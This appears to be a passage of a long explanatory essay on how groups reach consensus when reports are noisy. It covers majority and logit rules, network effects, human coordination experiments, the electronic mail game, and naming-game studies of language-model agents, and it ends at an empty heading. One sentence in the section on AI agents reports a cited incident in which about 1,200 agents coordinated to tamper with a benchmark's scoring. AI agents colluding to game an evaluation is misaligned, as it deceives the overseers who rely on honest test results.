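d'Amore and Ziccardi built their proof of tie-breaking on the same two steps. In every round, chance has a fixed probability of producing a lead of at least a few times √n agents. Once the lead is that big, it grows by a constant factor in the next round unless the group is unlucky, and bad luck becomes rapidly less likely as the lead grows. A failed attempt costs only a few rounds, so below the threshold the whole process takes a time proportional to log n. Squaring the size of the group therefore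 only doubles the wait. A hundred million agents would need about 23 rounds without noise and 50 at f = 0.10.

The copying rule does not amplify a lead, so the lead fluctuates randomly until it reaches 100%. Without noise, 10,000 agents starting from a tie would take about 14,000 rounds to agree, compared with about 15 under the three-sample rule. The undecided-state rule that d'Amore and colleagues studied is nearly as fast as the three-sample rule. Without noise, its lead grows by a third each round, so a hundredfold increase takes 16 rounds and 16 messages per agent. The three-sample rule needs 34 messages per agent for the same increase.

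### How long a majority lasts

Below the threshold, d'Amore and Ziccardi's theorem guarantees that near-consensus lasts at least n^c rounds, but it probably lasts much longer. Near the threshold, one can estimate its lifetime by treating the lead as a particle that random kicks must push over a hill. At f = 0.15, this gives roughly 6,000 rounds before a group of 500 agents switches to the other colour, 350,000 for 1,000 agents, and over a billion for 2,000. The lifetime grows exponentially with the size of the group, while the time to reach near-consensus grows only logarithmically.

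When a disturbance moves a lasting majority slightly away from its steady lead, each round shrinks the deviation to 6f times its previous size. At f = 0.05 the deviation falls by 70% in one round. At f = 0.13 it takes nearly three rounds to halve, and at f = 0.16 it takes 17. The majority is still 87% at f = 0.13, but the group takes about five times as long to recover from a shock as it does at f = 0.05, so slow recovery might serve as a warning while the majority still looks healthy.

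Above the threshold, at f = 0.20, a unanimous group of 10,000 falls to a chance-level lead of 0.01 in about 40 rounds.

### Replacing a worse convention

Now suppose the group has agreed on red, the worse choice, since matching on red earns 1 point and matching on blue earns 2. An agent who turns blue alone loses points, so under logit choice this happens only rarely.

The group can reach blue only by passing through states with a lower potential (the total of blue matches at 2 points each and red matches at 1). Each step that lowers the potential by one point is about e^β times rarer, while steps that raise it are easy. The barrier B is the furthest the potential falls below its starting value on the best route to blue. When β is large, the wait grows roughly as e^(βB). B depends heavily on the network.

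| Network | Barrier from all red to all blue |
|---|---|
| Ring of any size | 2 points |
| Large square grid | 6 points |
| Complete network of 30 | 155 points |
| Complete network of 100 | 1,683 points |

On the ring, the first agent to turn blue loses two points. Its neighbour then has one blue neighbour and one red one, so choosing blue earns it 2 points and choosing red earns it 1. From there, each new blue agent raises the potential. At β = 2, an agent with two red neighbours turns blue 1.8% of the time, and an agent at the edge of a blue patch chooses blue 88% of the time. Patches start in many places at once and grow by about three-quarters of an agent per round at each end. Most of the ring is blue after about ten rounds, whether it has a hundred agents or a million.

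On a grid, a blue patch must reach a certain size before growth is beneficial. A block of nine blue agents has the same potential as no blue at all. Beyond that size, one agent must still make a mistake to start a new row along the side of the block, but the rest of the row can then gain by following. In a complete network, a small group of blue agents has no local advantage, so about a third of the whole group must turn blue before anyone benefits from choosing it.

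Ellison (1993) showed in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that when players in a large population meet at random, their past largely determines how they play, because the long-run prediction takes too long to come true. When they interact with a few people nearby on a circle, the better-placed option spreads quickly. Montanari and Saberi (2008) extended this to general networks in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*. They proved that when choices are nearly error-free, the time until the whole group has switched grows exponentially with β times a barrier of the kind in the table, calculated for the slowest part of the network.

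On grids and other networks where links only join agents who are physically close, the barrier stays bounded as the group grows. On networks with random links, it grows in proportion to the size of the group, so the wait grows exponentially. When each agent has four random links, this holds as long as blue's payoff is less than three times red's. Adding enough long-distance links to a grid has the same effect. If long links are rarer, the switch spreads much as it does on a grid, but small, tightly knit pockets delay its final stages.

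Random links help a majority survive noise that would destroy it on a grid, but for the same reason they make a bad majority harder to dislodge.

Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, proved bounds on the number of single updates until a group's state hardly depends on where it started. When one option is best whatever the others do, this number has a ceiling that does not depend on β. In coordination games it has none, and sharper choices can make the wait as long as one likes. If mismatches pay nothing, the number of updates on any network is at most

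2n³ (naβ + 1) e^(χ(a + b)β)

where a is the larger payoff and b the smaller. The number χ is the network's cutwidth. To find it, line the members up in the order that minimises the largest number of links crossing any gap in the line. A ring has a cutwidth of 2, and a complete network of 100 has one of 2,500. The bound is generous. For a ring of 100 at β = 2 it allows more than 10¹⁴ updates, although most of the ring turns blue within about a thousand. Its value lies in showing which feature of a network can cause long delays.

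Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues showed in *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011) that a group's behaviour is often predictable well before it reaches its long-run pattern. When both colours pay equally and choices are sharp enough, a complete network that starts with a clear majority soon settles close to unanimity on that colour, and stays there for a time that grows faster than any power of n. A ring also approaches unanimity, but the starting shares determine only how likely each colour is to win. If 60% of the ring starts blue, it ends up all blue about 60% of the time. When blue pays more, a small number of blue agents at the start is enough to make all blue nearly certain.

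### When randomness makes change fast

These exponential waits assume that agents hardly ever make mistakes. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, asked what happens when they make more. In their model, blue pays 1 + α per match and red pays 1. An agent with a share x of its neighbours on blue chooses blue with probability

p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(β(1 − x) − β(1 + α)x))

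Here β multiplies the average score per neighbour instead of the total used earlier, so an agent with a hundred neighbours errs as often as one with two. In an all-red group, an agent chooses blue with probability 1/(1 + e^β), which Kreindler and Young call the initial error rate.

A guarantee for every network must hold even for those that arrange the blue agents as unhelpfully as possible. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, the share of blue among an agent's neighbours, averaged over all agents, equals the share of blue in the whole group. The arrangement affects only how the share varies from agent to agent. Kreindler and Young therefore replaced the S-shaped curve p(x) with the highest convex curve that lies nowhere above it, which covers the worst possible variation. Let μ be the height of that lower curve at x = ½, minus ½. If μ is positive, the blue share rises on average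 whenever blue is in the minority, and the average number of rounds until blue has half the group is less than 0.42/μ. For networks with unequal numbers of neighbours, the limit is 1/μ, and agents with more links count for more in the blue share.

For example, suppose blue's payoff is twice red's (α = 1) and the initial error rate is 10% (β = 2.2). The lower curve is then 0.537 at x = ½, so μ is 0.037 and the wait is at most 27 rounds on any network. If people reconsider once a week, that is about six months. With an initial error rate of 5%, the guarantee requires α to be above about 0.83. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) later proved a network-independent limit that also covers networks with one-way links.

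The real wait can be much shorter than this limit. A complete network of 100 agents with α = 1 is a good test, because complete networks were the slowest case above. The average wait until half the agents are blue is the sum of the expected times spent at each possible number of blue agents.

| Initial error rate | β | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | about 300 million rounds |
| 2% | 3.9 | about 20,000 rounds |
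| 5% | 2.9 | 13 rounds |
| 10% | 2.2 | 4 rounds |

The change is so abrupt because at 1% and 2% the group has a stable, mostly red state that only a run of coincidences can break. At 5%, that state no longer exists. The few agents who choose blue by mistake lead a few more to choose it, and the blue share rises without needing such a run.

Misreports can also shorten the wait. Suppose the initial error rate is 1%, but agents average their reports, take them at face value, and f is 0.10. An all-red group then looks 10% blue, which raises the chance of choosing blue from 1% to about 4%. The stable red state disappears, and the wait falls from 300 million rounds to about 15.

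### The same noise undoes good conventions

Kreindler and Young's result concerns the risk-dominant option, which they point out need not be the one that pays everyone most. In the stag hunt, the risk-dominant option is hunting rabbit. With the earlier payoffs of 3 and 2, hunting rabbit beats hunting stag by 2 − 3(1 − y) = 3y − 1 points when a share y of the neighbours hunt rabbit. Blue beats red by the same amount in the example above when a share y of the neighbours are blue.

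The table therefore also shows how long 100 stag hunters would keep a good convention. With an initial error rate of 1%, they would hunt stag for about 300 million rounds before half of them switched to rabbits. An initial error rate of 5% would shorten this to 13 rounds. Keeping the rate at 1% but adding misreports at f = 0.10 would shorten it to about 15. A group that adds noise to escape a bad convention needs to know which way the noise will push it.

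When the two options have equal payoffs, noise favours neither, but a group that leaves one convention easily will also leave the next one easily. This drawback is smallest when noise favours the better option. With an initial error rate of 10% and a payoff for blue twice that for red, the group settles at about 99% blue. If blue's payoff is only 20% higher, the group still leaves red quickly but settles at 89% blue.

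### Speed and connectivity in human groups

Most evidence on people is about how fast a group first agrees, and better-connected groups agree faster. *Consensus, Cohesion and Connectivity* (Bruggeman, 2016) explains this with a measure called algebraic connectivity (λ₂). If each person's opinion moves steadily towards the average of their neighbours' opinions, the slowest-fading pattern of disagreement shrinks in proportion to e^(−λ₂t), so it halves every 0.69/λ₂ units of time.

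Networks with the same number of links can have different values of λ₂. Seven people could form a wheel, with one person in the centre and six around the rim, or a bow-tie, in which two groups of four share one member. Both networks have 12 links and the same average distance between members, but λ₂ is 2/3 for the wheel and 1/3 for the bow-tie, so opinions in the bow-tie should take twice as long to converge.

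In *Collective memory, consensus, and learning explained by social cohesion*, Bruggeman (2024) tested the idea on an experiment by Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik in which 36 people tried to settle on one colour. The experimenters started with six dense clusters joined in a chain by single links, then rewired a growing share of the links at random. Bruggeman gives the following figures.

| Share of links rewired | λ₂ | Average time to consensus |
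|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 158 s |
| 10% | 0.105 | 63 s |
| 20% | 0.197 | 49 s |
| 40% | 0.304 | 29.5 s |
| 60% | 0.327 | 27 s |
| 100% | 0.330 | 20.5 s |

Agreement is faster in networks with a higher λ₂, and most of the gain comes from the first few rewired links. But the size of the effect does not match the averaging model. λ₂ rises about 40-fold between the first row and the last, so the time should fall 40-fold, but it falls only about eightfold. Bruggeman fitted a curve in which time is inversely proportional to λ₂ to the power 0.434, while the averaging model gives a power of 1. Among the last three networks, λ₂ hardly changes while the time falls by almost a third, so something else must also affect the time.

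The evidence is also thin and covers only six networks. Without access to the raw data, Bruggeman and two colleagues measured the times with a ruler on an enlarged print of the original graph. Their measurements agreed almost perfectly, so measurement error is probably the smallest problem. The exact networks were not available either, so the values of λ₂ are averages over a thousand simulated networks for each level of rewiring. The article reports no statistics of fit. Rewiring also shortened the average distance between players from 3.6 links to 2.2, and six data points cannot convincingly separate the effect of distance from that of λ₂.

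Centola and Baronchelli's naming game fits this pattern. The groups that stayed split were on a ring-like network (λ₂ = 0.08) or a random one (λ₂ = 0.26), while groups whose members met a new partner every round (λ₂ = 1.04) always agreed. The comparison covers only three kinds of network, so it supports the general pattern more than any particular curve.

In both experiments the players saw their neighbours' true choices. Jones and Christakis added false reports but kept the same network throughout, so nobody has measured whether extra links speed people up by the same amount when some reports are wrong. Bruggeman expects connectivity to protect a group against moderate noise, because a message that goes wrong on one path can arrive intact on another, but expects even a well-connected group to repeat mostly false information to itself when there is a lot of noise.

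## Can a group correct for false reports?

The simplest correction is to ask the same neighbour more than once. If a blue neighbour sends three reports and each is false with probability f = 0.1, independently of the others, the majority is false 2.8% of the time. With five reports the majority is false 0.86% of the time, and each further pair of reports cuts the error rate to about a third. Akyol and Vasconcelos call this decoding, because the agent first settles on one colour for each neighbour and then acts on those colours.

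An agent can also average the reports without settling on a colour, so that a neighbour who appears blue in four reports out of five counts as 80% blue. Averaging does not undo the pull towards an even split, because a blue neighbour's expected signal is still κ = 0.8 however many reports arrive. More reports only reduce the signal's variance, to (1 − κ²)/K for K reports.

The table returns to the agent with four blue neighbours, β = 2 and f = 0.1, and shows how often it picks red.

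| Reports per neighbour | Error rate after decoding | Picks red after decoding | Picks red after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.45% | 0.57% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 0.11% | 0.33% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 0.04% | 0.24% |
| No limit | 0 | 0.03% | 0.17% |

Five reports provide most of the benefit. Akyol and Vasconcelos found a similar result in simulations of 100 agents who averaged their reports, where five to ten reports per neighbour captured most of the possible gain. Each agent then needs five to ten times as many messages per decision.

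Checking a link repeatedly only corrects for false reports if the errors are independent from one check to the next. Checking a link again would not have helped Jones and Christakis's players within the 15 seconds that each error lasted. If 2% of a group's links were permanently false, repeated checks could not bring the error rate below 2%.

Getting the same information by a second route can help when repeating a report does not. Suppose every link has f = 0.1. Ann sees Bob's colour over their shared link, and two mutual neighbours each tell her what they see of it. A relayed report crosses two links, so it is false 18% of the time. The majority of the three reports is false 6.2% of the time, even if every link's error is frozen, because errors on different links are still independent.

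### When one member knows the answer

Large groups often lack stable links, and their members may be able to exchange only very short messages. In *Breathe before Speaking*, Feinerman, Haeupler and Korman (2013) asked how such a group could learn something that one member knows. In each round of their model, any member may send a single bit, "blue" or "red", to a randomly chosen member. The bit flips with probability f, which may be close to one half. At the start, one member, the source, knows the correct colour, and the others have no opinion.

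Two obvious strategies fail. If everyone immediately repeats the first message they hear, messages typically pass through about log n people, and each step multiplies their lean towards the truth by κ, so they become less reliable as they spread. If everyone waits for a second message before speaking, only the source speaks until someone has heard from it twice, which takes about √n rounds.

In Feinerman and colleagues' protocol, people wait for a set time before passing on what they hear. The source first speaks alone for a number of rounds proportional to log n/κ². Those who hear it stay silent until this phase ends, then repeat their opinion in every round. In each later phase, the newcomers also listen in silence, adopt a randomly chosen message from those they heard, and start speaking when the phase ends.

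Each phase shrinks the correct colour's lead but adds enough agents to keep it detectable. Suppose f is 0.3, so κ is 0.4. The first 100 listeners have a lead of about 0.4 for the correct colour, while chance alone would typically produce an imbalance of 0.1. If each phase brings in ten times as many newcomers as the one before, the next 1,000 have a lead of 0.16 against a chance imbalance of 0.03, and the 10,000 after them have 0.064 against 0.01. This works as long as the group grows by a factor of more than 1/κ² per phase, which is 6.25 here. Once every agent has an opinion, slightly more than half are right. The agents then repeatedly adopt the majority colour in their recent messages until all of them are right.

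The process takes a number of rounds proportional to log n/κ², with high probability. No protocol in this model can be faster by more than a constant factor, because agents would need about as many reports even if the source spoke to each of them directly. At f = 0.1, a thousand agents need about 19 direct reports each for all of them to be right at least 99% of the time, and a million agents need about 31. The protocol assumes a shared clock. Without one, it takes extra rounds proportional to log² n but no more messages.

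### Why listening can be slower than speaking

Feinerman and colleagues' members can stay silent, and noise never turns silence into a message. Boczkowski, Natale and colleagues (2018), in *Limits on reliable information flows through stochastic populations*, removed this one reliable element. In their model, everyone displays a message all the time, and each member looks at one randomly chosen member per round. Noise can turn any message into any other. With two possible messages, a misreport rate of f and s sources who agree with one another, the number of rounds before anyone can be fairly sure of the answer is at least proportional to

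nf/(s²κ²)

The time therefore grows in proportion to the size of the group, whereas in Feinerman and colleagues' model it grows with the logarithm of the size. With one source and f = 0.1, and leaving out constant factors, a thousand agents need 156 rounds in this model and 11 in theirs. A million agents need 156,000 rounds in this model and 22 in theirs.

The argument compares what an agent would see if the answer were blue with what it would see if the answer were red. An observation can differ between the two cases only if the agent looks at a source, which has probability s/n, and noise does not scramble the message, which contributes a factor of κ. Detecting a difference of size sκ/n takes about f × (n/(sκ))² observations. The group makes n observations per round, so it would need about nf/(s²κ²) rounds even if every agent could see all the observations. *Limits for Rumor Spreading in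 stochastic populations* (2017) shows that if each agent looks at k others per round, the limit falls only by a factor of k.

The limit holds even if agents have unlimited computing power, share a clock, and reliably know whom they are observing. It is of little use when there are more than about √n sources or when the noise is tiny. *Fast and Robust Information Spreading in the Noisy PULL Model* (2024) cites a protocol that gets close to the limit, finishing in time proportional to n log n, but the protocol is unlikely to occur in nature.

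This is consistent with the fast near-consensus that d'Amore and Ziccardi proved for the three-sample majority rule, because a single informed member cannot determine which colour the group will settle on. A noisy group can therefore reach agreement quickly even when it is slow to learn.

Boczkowski and colleagues describe ways around the limit. One is to stay with the same partner. When rock ants move house, an ant that knows the new nest leads another there, and the two stay in frequent contact. This is slow but gives the follower many chances to correct errors. Another is to use signals that are hard to mistake for each other. Suppose there are five possible messages in a row, and noise can turn a message only into one next to it. The source displays one of the two ends, and everyone else displays the middle message until they see an end, which they then copy. Noise can never make the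 middle message look like an end, so the correct answer spreads in about log n rounds. In effect, this code turns false reports into missing ones, and I think it is the most useful practical idea in this literature.

A reliable badge identifying the sources would help, but the limit that Boczkowski and colleagues can prove still grows with the cube root of the earlier expression. For a million agents, this limit is about 54 rounds.

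Boczkowski and colleagues also tested their prediction on desert ants, which recruit nestmates when they find food that is too big to carry alone. An ant passes on information mainly through its speed when it bumps into another. The researchers sorted the speeds into three messages and estimated from 278 encounters that any message could be mistaken for any other with a probability of at least 0.3. With three messages, a probability of 0.33 would mean that they carried no information. Across 24 experiments, an ant took longer to recruit two helpers when the group was larger, as the theory predicts. The evidence is modest because the groups had at most about ten ants and other effects of crowding could also cause delays.

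### Giving people another way to talk

In most of the human experiments described so far, players could communicate only through their choice of colour. *Does communication help people coordinate?* added text messages to a consensus game with 20 players and a one-minute limit. Players solved 60% of games without messages and 61% when they could write only to their network neighbours, but over 83% when their messages reached everyone.

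Messages from neighbours influenced people's decisions to switch more than the colours they could see did. But the messages mostly repeated what was already visible locally, so they gave little information about the rest of the group. Groups solved 77% of games when players could send only a count of neighbours on each colour, compared with 67% when they could write what they liked. Most of that difference came from networks with hubs.

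*Robust coordination in adversarial social networks* (Hajaj, Joveski and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of game to study deliberate sabotage, with 556 people playing 1,080 games. In each game, twenty players earned 20 cents each if they all chose the same colour within a minute, and zero, two or five hidden adversaries earned 40 cents each if the twenty failed. In half of the conditions, players could write to their neighbours.

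Messages raised the consensus rate by 23.5% with no adversaries, 35.1% with two and 54.5% with five. These are almost certainly relative gains, not percentage points. If they were points, at least 35.1% of the games with messages and two adversaries would have ended in consensus, and at least 54.5% of those with five. Together, that would be at least 49% of games with messages and adversaries, counting each game once per adversary. But Hajaj and colleagues also report the average number of messages an adversary sent in successful games, failed games and all games, and those averages imply that only about 41% succeeded, counted the same way. With no adversaries, 58% of games succeeded overall, so the relative gain of 23.5% probably means a rise from about 52% to 64%.

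The gain with no adversaries seems to conflict with the earlier result that messages to neighbours made no difference. Hajaj and colleagues attribute this to a progress bar in the earlier game, which showed how close the whole group was to consensus. Their own game had no such bar, so a message such as "5/5 red" gave players information about people they couldn't see. This explanation seems plausible, although no experiment compared the two displays directly.

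Adversaries did much of their damage through their position in the network. In 34% of games with five adversaries, some of the other players were connected to each other only through adversaries, and only about 15% of games with such a split ended in consensus. If two separated parts each reached agreement at the rate seen without adversaries, and chose their colours independently, both would settle on the same colour about 17% of the time. When five adversaries separated the group, messages nearly doubled the success rate, raising it to about the level expected by chance.

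The adversaries could also lie in their messages, but they were surprisingly restrained, sending 0.78 messages per game compared with 1.11 for ordinary players. When they reported their neighbours' colours, their average error, scaled by the number of neighbours, was 0.5, compared with 0.3 for ordinary players. They urged neighbours towards the locally less popular colour more often than ordinary players did, but only when the local majority was small. Hajaj and colleagues suggest that they were trying not to be caught. Ordinary players' reports were also inaccurate, so the messages meant to correct errors contained many of their own.

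Marking some players as trustworthy hardly helped. Neighbours could see that up to five members of the consensus team were not adversaries, but this made a clear difference only when there were five adversaries and players could send messages. Trusted players knew no more than anyone else about who the adversaries were, so adversaries could mislead them too.

None of these games displayed false colours. If they had, messages might have helped more, because players could have used them to check what the screen showed.

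### What a report is worth if you know the misreport rate

Jones and Christakis did not tell players that links could be false, while Salahshour and colleagues warned everybody, so neither experiment shows whether a warning helps. Probability theory does show what an ideal agent would do with one. If the agent believes, before looking, that a neighbour is blue with probability π, then after a blue report that probability becomes

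π(1 − f) / [π(1 − f) + (1 − π)f]

If π is one half and f is 0.1, a neighbour who reports blue is 90% likely to be blue. The report gives blue an expected lead of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is κ. So an agent with no other information should weight every report by κ. When all reports are equally reliable and both colours have the same payoff, this changes how confident the agent is but never which colour looks better.

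Prior knowledge matters far more. If the agent knows that about 90% of the group is blue, a blue report makes the neighbour 99% likely to be blue. A red report makes blue and red equally likely, because a false report from a blue neighbour is as likely as a true report from a red one. The table shows the result for the agent with four blue neighbours, one report from each, β = 2 and f = 0.1.

| What the agent assumes | Lead for blue per blue report | Lead for blue per red report | Picks red |
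|---|---|---|---|
| Every report is true | 1 | −1 | 3.3% |
| f = 0.1, colours equally likely | 0.8 | −0.8 | 4.0% |
| f = 0.1, 90% of the group is blue | 0.98 | 0 | 0.26% |

An agent who knows only f does slightly worse than one who believes every report, because it hesitates more but is no better at spotting errors. Knowing f helps when the agent can combine it with an idea of what the group is doing, perhaps from earlier reports. The agent in the last row treats two blue reports and two red ones as a lead of about 2 for blue, while the others treat them as a tie.

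The drawback is that agents respond slowly when the group really does change its choice. If the group has moved to red and all four neighbours are red, the agent in the last row still picks blue 63% of the time until it revises its belief about the group.

Knowing the misreport rate also helps when some links are more reliable than others, but the right weights depend on the question. In a coordination game, each neighbour is a separate source of points, so a report should count in proportion to its κ. Akyol and Vasconcelos's averaged reports weight links in the same way. If one neighbour with f = 0.01 shows blue and three with f = 0.2 show red, their weights are 0.98 and 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so the agent should choose red. If all four are instead reporting on one fact, such as whether a bridge is open, the weight of each report is ln((1 − f)/f), the log odds that it is true. The good report then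 has a weight of 4.6 and the three poor ones have a total of 4.2, so the agent should believe the good one.

### When a confirmation fails to arrive

People who worry that a message got lost usually ask for confirmation. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Ariel Rubinstein (1989) showed that doing so can make coordination impossible among perfectly rational players.

In a simplified version, Ann and Bob can each act or wait. A player who waits gets 0. A player who acts gets 1 if the moment is right and both act, and otherwise loses 2, so acting is worthwhile only for a player who is more than two-thirds sure that the other will act. The moment is right less than half of the time, and only Ann learns whether it is. If it is, Ann's computer sends Bob's a message. Bob's computer automatically confirms it, Ann's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message fails to arrive with probability ε,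 so the exchange eventually stops. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

If the moment is wrong, Ann's computer sends nothing and Ann waits. If Bob's computer has received nothing, the moment is probably wrong, so Bob waits too. Now suppose Ann's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message failed to arrive, with probability ε, or it arrived and the reply did not, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that it was Ann's own message is therefore

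ε / [ε + (1 − ε)ε] = 1/(2 − ε)

This probability is always more than one half, and at ε = 0.1 it is 53%. So Ann thinks it more likely than not that Bob has heard nothing and will wait, and she waits too. Bob, who has sent one confirmation and received no further reply, then reasons the same way about Ann. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so both players always wait, even when both know that the moment is right and have confirmed it many times.

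The conclusion depends on the payoffs. If acting together gave each player 2 and acting alone lost only 1, each would need to be only one-third sure that the other would act. At ε = 0.1, Ann would act despite the missing reply, since there is a 47% chance that Bob got the message, and the chain of reasoning would never start. That reasoning keeps both players from acting only when acting is the riskier choice in the sense used for the stag hunt.

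It also depends on the confirmations. Suppose Ann's computer sends one message and Bob's never replies. At ε = 0.1 Ann is 90% sure that Bob has received it, and Bob, on receiving it, is certain that Ann knows. Both can act, and the plan earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average when the moment is right. With automatic confirmations, acting after the first message would still earn 0.7 on average, but Ann would abandon the plan whenever no reply came. The missing reply would make her less sure that Bob had received the message, and she would then expect to lose 0.58 by acting.

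### Replies to the paradox

Rubinstein doubted that real people would behave this way and found it hard to imagine someone whose screen showed 17 messages still refusing to act.

Game theorists have answered the paradox in several ways. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, changed what counts as being close to common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A hundred confirmations produce a hundred levels of this, but after the last one each player still thinks the other probably did not receive it. Monderer and Samet instead required everyone to believe the fact with probability at least p, to believe with probability at least p that everyone else does, and so on. A single unconfirmed message that arrives meets this standard at p = 0.9, although it establishes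 far fewer levels of knowledge than a long exchange.

Another answer is that people don't reason through unlimited steps. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Tomasz Strzalecki, 2014) shows that players who think only a limited number of steps ahead can act together once they have exchanged enough messages, because they don't follow the chain of doubt all the way back to zero messages. *Coordinated Action in the Electronic Mail Game* (Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson, 2001) instead lets players choose whether to send and check messages. They can then settle on a short exchange and act on it.

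I find the limited-reasoning answer the most convincing explanation of how people behave, and the one-message example the most useful for design. That example suggests that a group with unreliable links should agree in advance which message is the signal to act, and should keep to that agreement even if a later confirmation doesn't arrive.

### Testing common knowledge on networks

*Coordination and Common Knowledge on Communication Networks* (Korkmaz, Capra and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people respond to common knowledge. Each of 165 online participants played in a group with four bots, without knowing that they were bots. Staying out of a joint project paid 50 units. Joining paid 150 if enough others joined and nothing otherwise. Some players needed one other player to join and some needed three. In half the treatments, players could tell their neighbours whether they would take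 part.

Without messages, people largely ignored the distinctions in the theory. When everybody was linked to everybody, the theory predicted that players who needed three others to join would all join if they could see the whole network, because everyone's needs would then be common knowledge. It predicted that none would join if they could see only their own links. But 61% to 79% joined when they could see the whole network, and 59% to 79% joined when they could see only their own links.

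Messages moved people much closer to the predictions, sometimes by making them less willing to join. When players could see only their own links, the theory predicted that nobody would join if they needed only one other participant but their neighbours all needed three. Of these players, 86% joined without messages and 18% joined with messages.

This is weaker support for common knowledge than it may seem. The bots always told the truth about their plans, so a player could believe them without reasoning about what others knew. A player also needed to be only one-third sure of success to join, which may be why so many joined without messages. No message was lost or false, so the experiment did not test the doubt that the electronic mail game depends on.

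Korkmaz and colleagues then simulated the behaviour they had observed on two real networks of students, where common knowledge formed within cliques, groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. In the experiment, players who needed many others to join with them joined only 64% to 79% of the time when the theory predicted that they would. Yet the simulated networks ended up close to the theoretical prediction, because many students belonged to several cliques. Someone with a 64% chance of joining through one clique has an 87% chance with two and 95% with three, if the chances are independent.

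## Do groups of AI agents behave like these models?

The update rules in the earlier sections are mostly assumptions, but researchers can measure the rule that a language-model agent follows. Such an agent is a program that sends a prompt to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and acts on the reply. The prompt usually describes the game and lists what the agent has recently seen, so researchers can give one model thousands of histories and record what it chooses.

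Groups of such agents also exist outside games. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised joint efforts to tamper with a benchmark's scoring.

The most basic assumption of network models, that agents respond to their neighbours' choices, holds for these agents. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) had agents play six games in which each saw the past choices of only some of the others. In all six, the choices an agent saw affected its next choice beyond the general trend in the group. In a game that rewarded players for differing, agents moved away from the choices they had seen.

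### Agreement as a lottery

Most of the evidence comes from naming games with two to ten possible words. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed in 2025 that language-model agents that meet in random pairs and score points when their words match all come to use the same word. Passaro and colleagues add that such groups can develop a bias that the individual agents lack.

In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) gave agents no reward for matching. In each exchange, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory. Groups running on GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 still agreed on a label, and with three neutral labels the winning label varied from run to run.

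An agent undecided between labels still has to say one. The listener treats that label as evidence and becomes slightly more likely to say it later, so a random choice can spread through the group. If agents could send each other exact probabilities, a perfectly undecided group would stay undecided. Tanaka tested this by letting GPT-4o agents say several labels at once, which conveys their leanings more accurately. The early drift towards agreement slowed in proportion to the number of labels.

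This is a gentler version of the copying rule, and it reaches agreement at a similar speed. In both models, the number of exchanges needed grew roughly with the square of the group's size.

Chance matters less in larger groups. When the labels were "Dog" and "Cat", either could win in a group of 8, but Cat won consistently in groups of 800. In Tanaka's model, the odds in favour of a slightly preferred label grow exponentially with group size. If Cat won 60% of the time among 8 agents, it would win 98% of the time among 80.

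### Stronger models amplify the majority

Each of Tanaka's groups ran on a single model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mixed eight agents from each of three models in the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each agent's memory started with 20 copies of its own model's label, a meaningless five-letter string. In each exchange, a random speaker said one label, and a random listener replaced the oldest label in its memory with that one.

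In all seven model families tested, with 108 trials per family, the group most often settled on the strongest model's label. With only two models and two labels, the group settled on the larger model's label in 67% of trials for both GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude 5 and 83% for Qwen 3.5. When the group combined three models of similar size from different families, it settled on their labels in 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, fairly close to an even split.

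Minegishi and colleagues explain the pattern by assertion strength, w, which measures how much an agent exaggerates the majority in its memory. An agent with w = 0 says each label in proportion to its share of the memory. The fitted w was 2.52 for the smallest Gemma 4 model and 3.44 for the largest. If there are two labels and an agent's memory holds 12 of one and 8 of the other, the majority label makes up 60% of the memory. Under their equation, the smallest model would say that label about 72% of the time and the largest about 77%.

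This exaggeration is the same kind of amplification that lets a majority rule overcome noise. With two labels and a nearly even split, the equation multiplies a lead by 1 + w/2, while the three-sample majority rule multiplies it by 1.5. The equation fits only roughly. For Gemma 4, its predicted round-to-round changes in the group's speech had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual changes. That comparison rescaled both, so it tested the pattern of the changes better than their size.

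The time to agreement also points to amplification. As groups went from 3 to 24 agents, the number of exchanges rose 14- to 19-fold, roughly as N^1.3 to N^1.4, whereas the square law would give a 64-fold rise. Part of the gap may instead arise because each agent had to overwrite a memory full of its own label, and the number of exchanges this takes grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

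Another way to measure amplification is to show an agent the whole group's opinions at once. De Marzo, Castellano and García (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, proposed a rule for this case, which *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) restates. If m is one option's lead, an agent adopts that option with probability

½[tanh(gm) + 1]

This is the same S-shaped curve as logit choice. The majority force g is the factor by which a small lead grows, so a group can agree only if g is above 1. It tends to fall as groups get larger, so some models have a critical group size beyond which they cannot agree. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* traces the fall to how agents read long lists. Agents always recognised a 75–25 majority, but they got worse at spotting a slight one as the list got longer.

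Misreports shrink the visible lead to κm, so g would have to exceed 1/κ, which is 1.25 at f = 0.1. Since g falls with group size, the largest group that could still agree would be smaller than without misreports.

### Do the agents average?

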